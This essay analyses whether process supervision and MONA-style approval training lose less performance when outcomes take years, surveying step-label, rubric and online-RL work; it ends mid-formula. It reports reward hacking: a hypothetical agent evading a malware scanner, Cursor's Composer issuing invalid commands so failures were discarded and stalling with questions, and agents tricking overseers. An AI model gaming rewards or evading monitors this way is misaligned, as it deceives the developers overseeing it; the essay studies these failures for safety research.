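# Why process supervision may cost less performance when outcomes are slow to arrive

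## What is process supervision, and why might it cost performance?

Process supervision trains an AI system on judgements of the steps it takes. A person or another model makes these judgements without seeing what the steps later lead to. The main alternative, outcome supervision, trains the system on a signal that depends on what happens after it acts. Some AI safety researchers favour process supervision because a system that isn't rewarded for results has less incentive to get them by unacceptable means. Process supervision is expected to reduce performance, because a system trained on results can discover effective methods that no judge would have thought to reward. One argument is that this loss is smaller in fields where results take years, since no developer there can train on results directly and all of them have to use some substitute. Researchers use both "process" and "outcome"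 for several different things, so assessing this argument requires some care with the terms.

### Three things called "outcomes"

Much of this training happens through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat what earned it. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes a simple case in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its language model wrote 16 solutions to each problem in mathematics, programming or logic, and a program checked the final answers. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* gives a simplified account in which a correct answer earned 1 and anything else 0. The training algorithm then subtracted the group's average reward from each reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so each right solution scores about +1.7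 and each wrong one about −0.6. The next update makes the model more likely to write as it did in those 4 solutions, without any feedback on which steps helped.

The word "outcome" causes no confusion there, because the right answer is what people want and a program can check it immediately. An AI system might instead advise a manufacturer on a new product, such as a folding electric bicycle. The company asks whom to sell it to, what to charge and which features to build first, and the system writes a launch plan.

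A manager, or another AI model, could read and score the plan that afternoon. The plan is then a *judged product*, a finished piece of work that somebody scores before its consequences are known. The company could instead launch the bicycle and use its first-year earnings. Those earnings are a *surrogate*, a measurement taken in the world soon after the action. The company ultimately cares about the profit the bicycle has made by the time shops stop selling it, perhaps six years later. That profit is the *final outcome*, and the six years are the *outcome delay*. The manager's score and the first-year earnings are both *proxies*, signals that stand in for the final outcome during training.

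A developer who trains "on outcomes" could be using any of the three, and arguments about process supervision go wrong when the meaning of "outcome" changes partway through. Researchers who work on mathematics treat a grade for the finished answer as outcome supervision, because the answer comes at the end of the reasoning. Some safety researchers treat a grade for a finished plan as process supervision, because nobody has carried out the plan yet. Both usages make sense, but a single score for a whole plan has features of both kinds of supervision. It doesn't depend on real-world consequences, yet it leaves the system free to reach the plan by any route that ends in a high score.

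### Step labels in mathematics

The term "process-based" became common in machine learning through work on school arithmetic. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of the two approaches on a natural-language task. They used a language model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. For outcome supervision, the model trained on only those of its own solutions that ended in the right number. For process supervision, it learned to imitate worked solutions written by people. The group also trained *reward models*, which are networks that predict a score. One kind learned from final answers and another from human annotations. The annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 attempted solutions,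 producing 9,856 step labels.

The two approaches had similar error rates on final answers. The outcome-trained model got 23.5% of the problems wrong and the imitator 22.3%, and these rates fell to 16.6% and 14.8% when a reward model trained on final answers chose among 96 attempts. But among solutions with the right final answer, 12.4% of those from the outcome-trained model contained a wrong step, compared with 3.8% for a model that used step labels throughout. This gap is a rough estimate because human raters disagreed a good deal about what counted as a mistake. The 12.4% could be anything from 2.1% to 22.8%, depending on whether both raters had to agree.

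Two details matter for fields where results arrive slowly. The annotators had a reference solution, which no judge of a six-year product plan will have. Also, the reward model trained only on final answers gave scores that agreed better with the human step labels than with its own training labels. Apparently, a model can learn to judge steps from results alone when there are plenty of them, although the researchers warned that the effect might be specific to this dataset.

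*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model and harder problems. People labeled the steps of 75,000 solutions to difficult mathematics questions from the MATH dataset as positive, negative or neutral, producing 800,000 labels. A reward model trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied the probabilities to score the whole solution. When used to choose the best of many attempts at each of 500 held-out problems, it picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time. On new exam questions in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers.

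The training sets behind those two reward models differed in size and selection, so the group ran a second, small-scale comparison that applied different kinds of label to the same solutions. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data tested. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), called this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better, but said it was unknown whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

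That result doesn't show whether step labels stop a model from learning something new, because Lightman and colleagues never trained the model that wrote the solutions with RL. They compared two ways of choosing among solutions that a fixed model had already produced. They also used mathematics problems, where an annotator can check whether a step is correct. There is no comparable fact to check on the day somebody proposes "Price the bicycle at 1,900 euros."

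Since then the field has moved in two directions. One group of researchers kept the step labels but automated the labelling. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) sorts the methods into human, automated and semi-automated, which trade accuracy against scale. In a common automated method, the rollout, researchers have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, used neither human labellers nor rollouts. They computed a confidence score for each step from how strongly the model favours some of its specialised sub-networks over others. A reward model trained on these scores did at least as well as one trained on rollouts in all 30 of their test settings. Engineers now use such reward models to check reasoning, guide search and supply rewards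 for RL.

These labels still apply to steps, but they no longer match what safety researchers wanted. A rollout label summarizes results, and a confidence score contains no judgement from an overseer.

DeepSeek, by contrast, dropped reward models for reasoning tasks, both those that scored steps and those that scored results. Its engineers had found that models learn to exploit reward models in large-scale RL, and that retraining the reward models is expensive. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes two further reasons the company gave up on step-level reward models after trying them early on: it is hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Trained with equally weighted rewards for correct final answers and correct formatting, DeepSeek's first reasoning model improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a competition mathematics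 test. This suggests that training on results is at least competitive with process supervision when a program can check the answer within seconds.

### Steps that people understand

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), by Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought, describes process supervision more broadly than as a way to grade arithmetic. It places machine learning systems on a spectrum, from those that people build out of subtasks they can understand, directly supervising each reasoning step, to those that a developer optimises as a whole for the final result. Ought wanted people to be able to trust AI systems in the way engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope. The engineers expected it to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed or fail.

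One worked example is a literature review on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The system clarifies the question, searches for studies, and checks whether each one studied similar people, whether it was a randomised trial and how biased it might be. It discards the studies that fail these checks and combines the rest. Each step is short and makes sense by itself, so a person can demonstrate or grade it without waiting to see whether the patient feels better. Most of the difficulty is in dividing a long task into such steps, and for many tasks nobody knows how to do this.

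Ought also applies the idea to a business adviser whose decisions include product launches. The outcome version trains a network on business returns or another long-term measure. The process version imitates decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who uses AI tools to help evaluate them. In a mixed version, people shortlist options that look about equally good, and an opaque predictor of long-term results picks among them. Ought expects most real systems to be mixtures. It also expects steady pressure towards outcome-based training, because a developer can nearly always do better on any single measure by optimising the whole system at once, after which the parts no longer have meaning on their own.

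### Approval in place of consequences

A different version of process supervision traces back to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who proposed "approval-directed agents" in 2014. Holden Karnofsky, who credits conversations with Christiano and others, describes it in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022). In process-based training, as he describes it, the AI's task is to produce a plan that looks good to humans. The reward depends on whether the plan makes sense to them, not on how well it works.

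Karnofsky's version drops Ought's requirement that people understand the pieces. It requires only that no training signal depend on what happens in the real world. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, gives an example in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023). Suppose a system thinks for five hours in a way that nobody can follow and then proposes to send a certain email. This still counts as process supervision, provided the system had no contact with the outside world during those hours and the judges score the proposal before anyone sends it.

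Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this into mathematics at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They begin from the ordinary RL objective, which in a lighter notation than theirs looks like this:

$$a_i = \arg\max_{a}\Big( r_i(a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i}\, r_T \,\big|\, a\big]\Big)$$

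Here $a_i$ is the action that training teaches the system to take at step $i$, and $\arg\max_a$ picks, out of all the possible actions $a$, the one that makes the bracket largest. The reward for taking action $a$ in the situation at that step is $r_i(a)$. The rewards at later steps are $r_{i+1}$, $r_{i+2}$ and so on up to $r_T$, where $T$ is the last step of the task. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off. $\mathbb{E}[\dots \mid a]$ is an average over what the system may do later, and how the world may respond, once it has taken action $a$. The whole expression asks for the action with the largest sum of reward now and expected reward later. MONA deletes the sum over later steps and puts a forecast in its place:

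$$a_i = \arg\max_{a}\big( r^I_i(a) + r^A_i(a)\big)$$

Here $r^I$ is any reward the step earns immediately, and $r^A$ is the *approval reward*, an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

Suppose the bicycle adviser works in three steps. It chooses a panel of customers, designs the bicycle, and shows the design to the panel, whose enthusiasm supplies a reward. With $\gamma = 1$, and with $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ for the rewards that arrive at each step, the training signals look like this:

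| Step | Ordinary RL trains it on | MONA trains it on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the panel | $r_1 + r_2 + r_3$ | $r^I_1 + r^A_1$ |
| 2. Design the bicycle | $r_2 + r_3$ | $r^I_2 + r^A_2$ |
| 3. Show the design to the panel | $r_3$ | $r^I_3 + r^A_3$ |

Suppose the panel's score is the only immediate reward. A representative panel gives the design a 5, and a panel of people who already love the brand gives it a 9. Ordinary RL uses the 9 to reinforce the choice made in step 1, so the adviser learns to pick fans. Under MONA, the panel's score trains only step 3. Step 1 is trained on the overseer's forecast of usefulness, which might be 3 for the representative panel and 1 for the fans, so the adviser learns to pick the representative panel. This works even if the overseer doesn't suspect a trick, as long as they see no good reason to choose a panel of fans.

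MONA has two ingredients, and either can be used without the other. One is the approval reward, which is based on a forecast of a step's consequences and never on what the step turned out to do. Overseers may take as long as they like to make the forecast, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest using prediction markets or whole research projects. But overseers may not run the step in the world and score what follows. This rules out rollout labels of the kind now common in mathematics.

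Rewards also do not pass back to earlier steps. If a developer used a careful overseer's forecasts as rewards in ordinary RL, the system could learn to use its early steps to arrange favourable judgements later. When Farquhar and colleagues removed either the forecasts or this restriction in their experiments, reward hacking returned. Uesato and colleagues had already kept rewards from passing back in one of their set-ups by treating each line of a solution as a separate episode.

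### Why people want it, and what it should cost

The main reason to use process supervision is to prevent reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal in a way the designers did not want. Any measure of results that a developer can compute leaves something out. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that is trained to make money with a computer and discovers ransomware. If its developers add a scanner for malicious code and penalise whatever it catches, further training may teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Karnofsky argues that process supervision leaves the agent much less to manipulate, because it can earn a higher reward only if a person reads its plan and approves it. The agent can still fool that person, but it can no longer raise its reward by manipulating bank accounts, customers or sensors in the outside world.

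By the same arithmetic, process supervision can reduce performance. Suppose the strange choice at step 1 of the bicycle example was to consult thirty couriers who happened to know which hinge breaks in winter, and that the 9 and the 5 now stand for real profit. The overseer sees no merit in consulting couriers and still forecasts a 1, so the adviser never learns to do it. This kind of training cannot distinguish a trick from a discovery when both look equally pointless in advance.

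The standard illustration is the 37th move AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played in its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Experts watching thought the move was a blunder and recognised it as brilliant only after the game. AlphaGo could find such moves because it had trained on wins and losses, including those from games against itself. An overseer scoring the move in advance would have given it a low score. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would struggle to produce move 37, and that almost by definition it collects less reward than ordinary RL. DeepSeek's engineers similarly thought that human patterns of reasoning might limit what their model could find, so they left its reasoning unconstrained.

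A system trained with process supervision can earn less reward and still give people as much of what they want, since some of the missing reward would have come from cheating. This does not apply to Go, where winning is exactly what the players care about. People can often recognise a good plan that they could not have written, and the system may explain its reasons before they score it, so relying on their approval does not limit the system to their own level.

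Estimates of the performance lost to process supervision range from OpenAI's negative figure in mathematics, where performance improved, to Byrnes's suspicion that a powerful system trained this way might get nothing significant done. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) falls in between. In its small gridworld experiment, a system trained under a learned overseer showed no reward hacking but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under a perfect overseer. The training runs were very short. These estimates mostly do not contradict each other. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well step labels help to pick out good solutions that already exist, while Byrnes was considering a system that has to find things out for itself over a long project, under overseers who know less about the project than it does.

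Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, distinguishes two kinds of competitiveness. *Training competitiveness* is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the training procedure without losing that lead. *Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. The 800,000 human labels behind the OpenAI result bear on training competitiveness, while losing move 37 bears on performance competitiveness.

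The *competitiveness cost* of process supervision is the performance that a developer gives up by using it instead of the best method a rival could feasibly use:

competitiveness cost = performance of the feasible rival − performance of the process-supervised system

Both terms refer to the final outcome, which for the bicycle adviser is profits over six years, whatever signal either system trained on. The *feasible rival* is the best-performing system that a competitor could build in the same field with the data and time available. That condition covers Hubinger's training side, because a method that takes too long or needs data nobody has cannot produce a feasible rival. AlphaGo could play many games to the end and learn from each result. A competitor training a bicycle adviser the same way would need thousands of launches, and each round of launches would take six years.

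## What is the argument, and does it match how developers train today?

A competitor that can't run thousands of six-year launches has to train its bicycle adviser on something other than six-year profit, and the substitute will probably work less well. The case for a smaller competitiveness cost in slow fields starts from that observation. It has four premises:

1. In some fields, final outcomes take years to arrive.
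2. Developers can hardly run RL directly on outcomes that take years.
3. A rival in such a field therefore has to train on a proxy.
4. Overseers' judgements of individual steps are a proxy of comparable quality.

If all four hold, process supervision gives up less performance in those fields than it would if results came quickly.

### What follows from the premises

Take one field and imagine it twice, once with results overnight and once with results after six years. Let $P$ be the performance of the process-supervised system, $R_{\text{outcome}}$ the performance of a rival trained on final outcomes, and $R_{\text{proxy}}$ the performance of a rival trained on the best proxy it can find. The cost in each case is:

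$$C_{\text{fast}} = R_{\text{outcome}} - P \qquad\qquad C_{\text{slow}} = R_{\text{proxy}} - P$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the saving that comes from delay:

$$C_{\text{fast}} - C_{\text{slow}} = R_{\text{outcome}} - R_{\text{proxy}}$$

The score no longer depends on $P$. An overseer who scores "Price the bicycle at 1,900 euros" this afternoon doesn't know the eventual profit, and would score it the same way if the profit were due tomorrow morning. The delay therefore doesn't weaken process supervision, but it deprives outcome supervision of its best training signal.

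Suppose that with overnight results, the rival's adviser would earn an average of 10 million euros per launch and the process-supervised adviser 7 million, so process supervision would cost 3 million. If results take six years, the rival uses first-year earnings instead, and its adviser averages only 8 million. The cost falls to 1 million, entirely because the rival's adviser does worse.

This assumes that the overseer is equally good whether outcomes arrive quickly or slowly, which is doubtful. A manager who had watched ten thousand launches succeed or fail overnight would forecast much better than one who has seen four in a career. If $P$ also falls with delay, the performance gap narrows by that much less, and it narrows at all only if the delay hurts outcome supervision more than it hurts the overseer's judgement.

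It is easy to slide from "the cost is smaller" to much stronger claims. In millions of euros per launch, with a cost of 3 million under overnight results, the possibilities look like this:

| Conclusion | Rival trained on a proxy | Process-supervised system | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cost is smaller | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| The cost is zero | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Process supervision wins | 6 | 7 | −1 |

Premises 1 to 3 and an equally good overseer are enough to make the cost smaller, even if step judgements are poor. If the process-supervised adviser earned only 2 million, the cost would still fall from 8 million to 6 million, although nobody would want to use the adviser. A cost of zero requires premise 4 in full, because step judgements would have to be as useful for training as the best proxy any competitor can find. They would have to be more useful than that proxy for process supervision to outperform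 outcome-based training. Competitors could then copy the method, so the lead might not last, but commercial pressure would push everyone towards the safer way of training.

### Who argues for which part

Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought come closest to making the whole argument. Their long-horizon tasks include forecasting over years or decades (the long-term consequences of vaccines, for example), policy and governance, personal and institutional planning, and AI alignment research. They say outcome data for these tasks is "somewhere between expensive and impossible" to gather. Their short-horizon tasks include keeping people engaged with videos and posts, persuading them in short conversations, developing physical technologies such as new toxic molecules, and predicting what will happen in the next 30 minutes. They worry that AI will become very good at the short-horizon tasks while people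 still lack help with the long-horizon ones. Process supervision would help correct this, provided somebody can reliably break the long tasks into short ones.

Ought's argument comes close to saying that process supervision performs better on long tasks, because it mostly compares process supervision with having no useful system. But a company that can't get data on six-year profits can still train a system on first-year earnings. Ought allows for this when it looks further ahead. If developers only know how to build outcome-based systems, it expects that people either won't be able to use AI for most of the tasks they care about or will have "highly effective systems optimizing for flawed objectives". Process supervision could perform considerably worse than a highly effective outcome-based system, even in a field where outcomes are slow to arrive.

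Ought also concedes that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end performed far better than systems with a designed structure. Developers in those fields could check a prediction against a label immediately, so the precedent is weaker for six-year plans. It still applies to some extent where a proxy, such as first-year earnings, is quick to compute, because a developer can optimise a whole system end to end for that proxy.

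In 2025, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, gave reasons for premise 2 while discussing whether AI systems could take over alignment research when it is so hard to tell good research from bad. Some hard questions, such as whether a business strategy made money, do get answered eventually. But Carlsmith pointed out that training on such distant results can take a long time, because each round has to finish before the next can start, and that there may be few results to train on. Steven Byrnes replied that people reached the moon without practising on earlier moon landings. Carlsmith doesn't use these problems with distant results to draw a conclusion about how much performance is lost by using process supervision. He does expect companies to put a lot of effort into evaluating product designs, business strategies and cancer research, because they can't automate that work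 otherwise. Better evaluation would help process supervision, but it would equally help the rival method of training on scores for finished plans.

Rohin Shah, the senior author of MONA, has addressed the worry about competitiveness more directly. In 2020 Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that approval-based training shifts the work of prediction from the agent to the human. Shah replied that somebody has to predict an action's long-term effects, since nobody can wait a century before giving feedback on it. In Ngo's example, an overseer who has to score an email today must guess how the recipient will respond, whereas a developer using ordinary RL can give it a zero for now and reward the agent when the answer arrives. That is a real advantage when the answer comes within days, but it disappears if the answer takes a hundred years. The exchange therefore covers premises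 1 to 3. Shah wanted humans to do the predicting because he did not trust the agent to pursue what people consider good. He also thought the overseer could plausibly be more intelligent than the agent, with help from methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. That gives premise 4 some support, although even a very capable overseer's step judgements might be a worse training signal than first-year earnings.

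Farquhar and colleagues' list of six ways to produce an approval reward also illustrates the effect of delay. In the safest, overseers predict how they would complete the task and approve a step if it would help them do so. In the next two, overseers predict how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, or have a market or research team predict it. In the fourth and fifth, the overseer or the agent plays the task out in a simulator, and approval depends on the simulated outcome. In the least safe, the overseer watches the task play out in the real world and calculates approval from the final reward, which is ordinary RL. They expect observed reward to rise and safety to fall as approval depends more on outcomes.

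A six-year delay makes the last option impractical for everyone but doesn't affect the safest ones. Farquhar and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. They consider MONA most valuable where measures of the outcome are *imperfect* and people may not be able to judge the agent's steps. They don't recommend it for present systems.

By 2025 Shah was saying that he had never objected to outcome-based RL on short tasks with checkable answers, and that he cared much more about the choice for long, "fuzzy" tasks. If he is right about where process supervision matters for safety, and the argument about delay also holds, the method would sacrifice the least performance roughly where it is most needed. But Shah also saw some signs that developers would use outcome-based RL on long, fuzzy tasks anyway, though he considered the question unsettled.

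Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, is the most pessimistic of the group. He expects process-based reinforcement to be uncompetitive. He finds it interesting to explore process-based and outcome-based reinforcement separately, but thinks it would be bad to mix them. He made no exception for fields where outcomes arrive slowly, though his remark was brief and may not have been about them. He also asked why companies weren't already using MONA if it was good for capabilities.

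### What developers reward in slow fields

Developers do train models on judgements, but mostly of finished work. They usually use a rubric, a list of criteria written for one question. A judge, typically another language model, checks the answer against the list, and the reward depends on which criteria the answer meets. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, describes how rubrics can supplement automatic checks in RL where a right answer exists, and can make RL possible where nothing can be checked automatically.

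The clearest case here is a project led from Meta, because its researchers turned to rubrics partly to avoid waiting for experimental results. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that writes better research plans. The ideal test of a plan is to carry it out, but experiments are slow and expensive, and in medicine it could be unethical to try the flawed plans that a model produces early in training. So they had a language model extract a research goal from each of 6,872 published machine learning papers, along with ten features that a good plan for that goal should have.

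The model being trained was given only the goal. A frozen copy of the same model graded its plan using the ten features, which made grading easier than planning. A feature counted only if the relevant part of the plan also followed all seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. The reward was the fraction of features satisfied, minus 1 if the plan exceeded 750 words or didn't follow the required format. A plan with seven of the ten features received 0.7, or −0.3 if it was over the word limit.

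Machine learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 goals. They preferred the trained model's plan to the original model's in 70% of comparisons. Asked which plan would lead to better research if somebody followed it exactly, they chose the trained model's 73.4% of the time. But they preferred its plans on feasibility in only 36.4% of cases, apparently because the grader was poor at noticing needless complexity. After about 120 training steps, the grader's scores kept rising, but a stronger model's scores no longer kept pace. This is *over-optimisation*, in which training raises a proxy measure so far that it no longer tracks what it stands for. The researchers used the model from step 100.

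Nobody carried out the plans, so the 73.4% is a forecast by experts, not a success rate. This limits the evidence and also illustrates premise 3, because even the final evaluation of the system used a proxy.

Medical question-answering works in a similar way. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model uses a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, marking each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Doctors write some rubrics themselves. HealthBench, a widely used test, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians, according to *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025). But clinicians' time is expensive, and *ClinAlign* (2026) says there is no scalable way to learn from their expertise because too few of their rubrics are available. Models may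 be able to write some of the rubrics instead. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), training with rubrics that the model wrote for itself worked about as well as training with physicians' rubrics for two of three models. In all this work, the reward depends on the quality of an answer, not on whether a patient got better.

*Autodata* (2026) describes a pipeline of AI agents that turns legal documents into training questions. One agent decides what to extract from a document, and another uses the document as a source of law to write a question in a client's voice and a weighted rubric. After RL on this material, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 0.329 to 0.482 on the legal part of PRBench, a test that also uses rubrics. A model from the same family that was about a hundred times larger but didn't have this training scored 0.446. A second grader gave all three models lower scores but ranked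 them in the same order. The gain is impressive for such a small model, but it shows only that training on rubrics makes a model better at satisfying rubrics, not whether clients would do better in court.

*LexReward* (2026) likewise turns a taxonomy of legal quality into rubrics for RL. In finance, *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) also uses guidance from subject experts to give agents more frequent rewards.

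*LegalEvolver* (2026), which trains an agent to predict court judgments, is an exception to the habit of grading only finished work. The agent has four search tools, and its reasoning can have three focuses, such as sentencing or how the law classifies the offence. Each of the twelve combinations of tool and focus has a rubric, and the reward includes a score for every tool call, so the training does supervise steps. But the developers derived the rubrics by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same cases, and they added the rubric score to a reward for the outcome. Kokotajlo thinks this kind of mixture is a bad idea, and it lacks the independence from results that MONA requires.

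### What developers reward when users respond at once

Code completion is at the other extreme. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains on these responses. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

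$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model learns to speak up only when $p$ is above 25%. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher than before.

Cursor later did the same with Composer, an agent that carries out larger coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and that Cursor can release an improved version every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

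Composer also learned to cheat. The training system discarded examples containing invalid commands, so the agent began issuing them deliberately when it was likely to fail. At another point it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward. If outcomes took six years to arrive, a developer training on an early measure could wait years for evidence that anything was wrong.

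Even Cursor's reward is a proxy. A programmer who presses Tab to accept a suggestion doesn't yet know whether the software will work, or whether anyone will be able to maintain it in three years. The survival of an edit in the code is also a proxy. But unlike a reward based on a legal or medical rubric, Cursor's reward comes from something that happened after the model acted.

Cursor expects Composer to work on longer tasks and to get user feedback only every few hours or less often. It plans to adapt its training to this rarer feedback, which it considers more informative because users will be judging a complete result. This is a small example of the trend Shah saw some signs of, in which developers extend outcome-based training to longer tasks, though so far the waits are only hours long.

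The contrast between coding and medicine doesn't show that developers use judges because of delay. GitHub trained the edit suggestions in its coding assistant, Copilot, by RL against a grader, although programmers respond to those suggestions just as quickly as Cursor's users do. Using a grader let GitHub train on a large stock of unlabelled code. In medicine, some quick feedback goes unused. OpenAI offers a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, whose reactions would be very valuable training data, but the company says it won't train on their conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Goel and colleagues do name slowness as a reason for using rubrics, alongside expense and ethics. Much of the other work on rubrics is motivated by the lack of an answer that a program can check, which is a different problem from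 delay.

The reason developers don't train on outcomes hardly affects how much performance process supervision gives up in a given field today. If rivals train on judges' scores, $R_{\text{proxy}}$ is the right comparison. The reason matters more for predictions. A new contract or law could give developers access to results they can't use now because of privacy, but it wouldn't shorten the six-year wait for the bicycle's profits.

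### Most rivals train on judged products

Premise 3 therefore describes practice fairly well, but the proxy in use is a score for the finished product. Goel and colleagues' research plans are judged products, because the model receives a single reward after it finishes a plan and before anybody runs an experiment. The ten grading criteria describe features of the finished text, not the steps the model took to produce it. The model could think at any length before writing, and the grader scored none of that thinking. The medical answers in *Rubrics as Rewards* are judged products too.

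Under Karnofsky's broad definition, this is already process supervision. MONA gives the same result for a plan that a model writes in one go. Farquhar and colleagues count a step as ending when the system receives a reward or a response from its environment, so the entire plan is one step and there are no later rewards to cut off. The safer method is then identical to its rival and loses no performance. This offers little reassurance about a future agent that runs a company for six years.

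The methods differ when an agent searches the web, runs code or talks to people over many steps and only its final report gets a score. Ordinary RL uses that score to reinforce every earlier step, including any that made the report look better than it was. A comment on *MONA Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, a forum post about the method, argues that an agent could more easily trick a person into approving the end result of a weeks-long task than a single step. If so, scores for finished work are a less reliable measure of its quality than they appear, and judgements of individual steps become more reliable relative to those scores as tasks get longer.

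But a judge who reads a finished report also knows more. Suppose the bicycle adviser consults the thirty couriers, learns which hinge breaks in winter and explains this in its launch plan. A manager reading the plan can see that the hinge matters and give the plan a high score, and ordinary RL then rewards the decision to talk to couriers. The overseer who scored that decision in advance gave it a 1. Neither the manager nor the overseer has waited six years to see the profits, but the adviser trained with ordinary RL has learned something that the process-supervised adviser has not.

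## Does a long delay by itself rule out training on real outcomes?

Premise 2 is that developers can hardly run RL on outcomes that take years. Whether they can depends on four quantities, and the delay is only one of them. The bicycle company has to wait six years before it learns anything, but it could launch forty bicycles in the same spring and have forty results six years later.

### Delay, cases, noise and change

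The delay, $D$, limits how often a system can act, see the results and update. A programme that lasts $L$ years allows about $L/D$ such rounds. Suppose researchers spend ten years improving a cancer treatment and judge it by five-year survival. They get results for the first patients in year 5, revise the treatment, and get results for the revised version in year 10. If they enrolled patients continuously, results would arrive continuously from year 5 onwards. But treatment started before year 5 could not be based on any of those results, so the researchers would still have time for only two rounds in which the second builds on the first.

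The amount of data each round produces depends on how many cases can run in parallel, not on how long the outcomes take to arrive. A round might include 20 patients or 200,000.

How many cases a developer needs depends on the noise in each outcome. To tell which of two options is better, a rough rule is that each option needs

$$n \approx \frac{8\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

cases, where $\Delta$ is the true difference between the two averages and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of individual outcomes. With that many cases, the true difference is about twice the standard error of the measured one. Suppose profits vary between bicycle launches with a standard deviation of 5 million euros, and a better pricing rule adds 1 million on average. The company then needs about 200 launches under each rule. The delay doesn't appear in this formula, so the company would need just as many launches if profits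 came in overnight.

The world may also change before the results arrive. Profits from a bicycle that went on sale six years ago reflect what customers wanted then, and a system trained on those profits could learn to serve a market that no longer exists.

### What delay adds to the loss

Learning theorists have studied delay mostly in *bandit problems*, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among a few options with uncertain payoffs. They measure performance by *regret*, the total payoff the learner misses by not choosing the best option every time.

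Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, worked out how regret changes when payoffs arrive late. If the payoffs are independent random draws from a fixed process, the expected regret after $n$ choices satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[R_n] \le \mathbb{E}[R_n^{\text{no delay}}] + \sum_i \Delta_i\, \mathbb{E}[G_i^*]$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is how much worse option $i$ is on average than the best option, and $G_i^*$ is the largest number of results for option $i$ outstanding at once. Delay adds a term to the regret without changing the rest.

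To prove this, Joulani and colleagues put an algorithm designed for immediate feedback inside a second algorithm that stores results. When the inner algorithm selects an option, the outer one supplies a stored result for that option. If none is stored, the outer algorithm keeps choosing that option in the real world until a result for it arrives. The inner algorithm runs just as it would without delay, because each option's results come from a fixed process and an old result is as informative as a new one.

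Suppose a company chooses between two pricing rules and launches bicycles at a steady rate for $L$ years, and each result arrives after $D$ years. At any time, at most a fraction $D/L$ of all its launches are awaiting results, so the delay adds an average loss of at most $\Delta \times D/L$ per launch, where $\Delta$ is how much more the worse rule costs per launch. If $\Delta$ is 1 million euros and the company launches bicycles for 30 years, a six-year delay costs it at most 200,000 euros per launch on average. This loss comes from choosing without information in the early years and is not evidence that the system is worse at the end.

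Delay does more damage when the payoffs don't come from a fixed process. In the *adversarial* version of the problem, the payoffs can follow any sequence, including one that an opponent has picked to mislead the learner. Joulani and colleagues' bound then becomes

$$(G^*+1)\; f\!\left(\frac{n}{G^*+1}\right)$$

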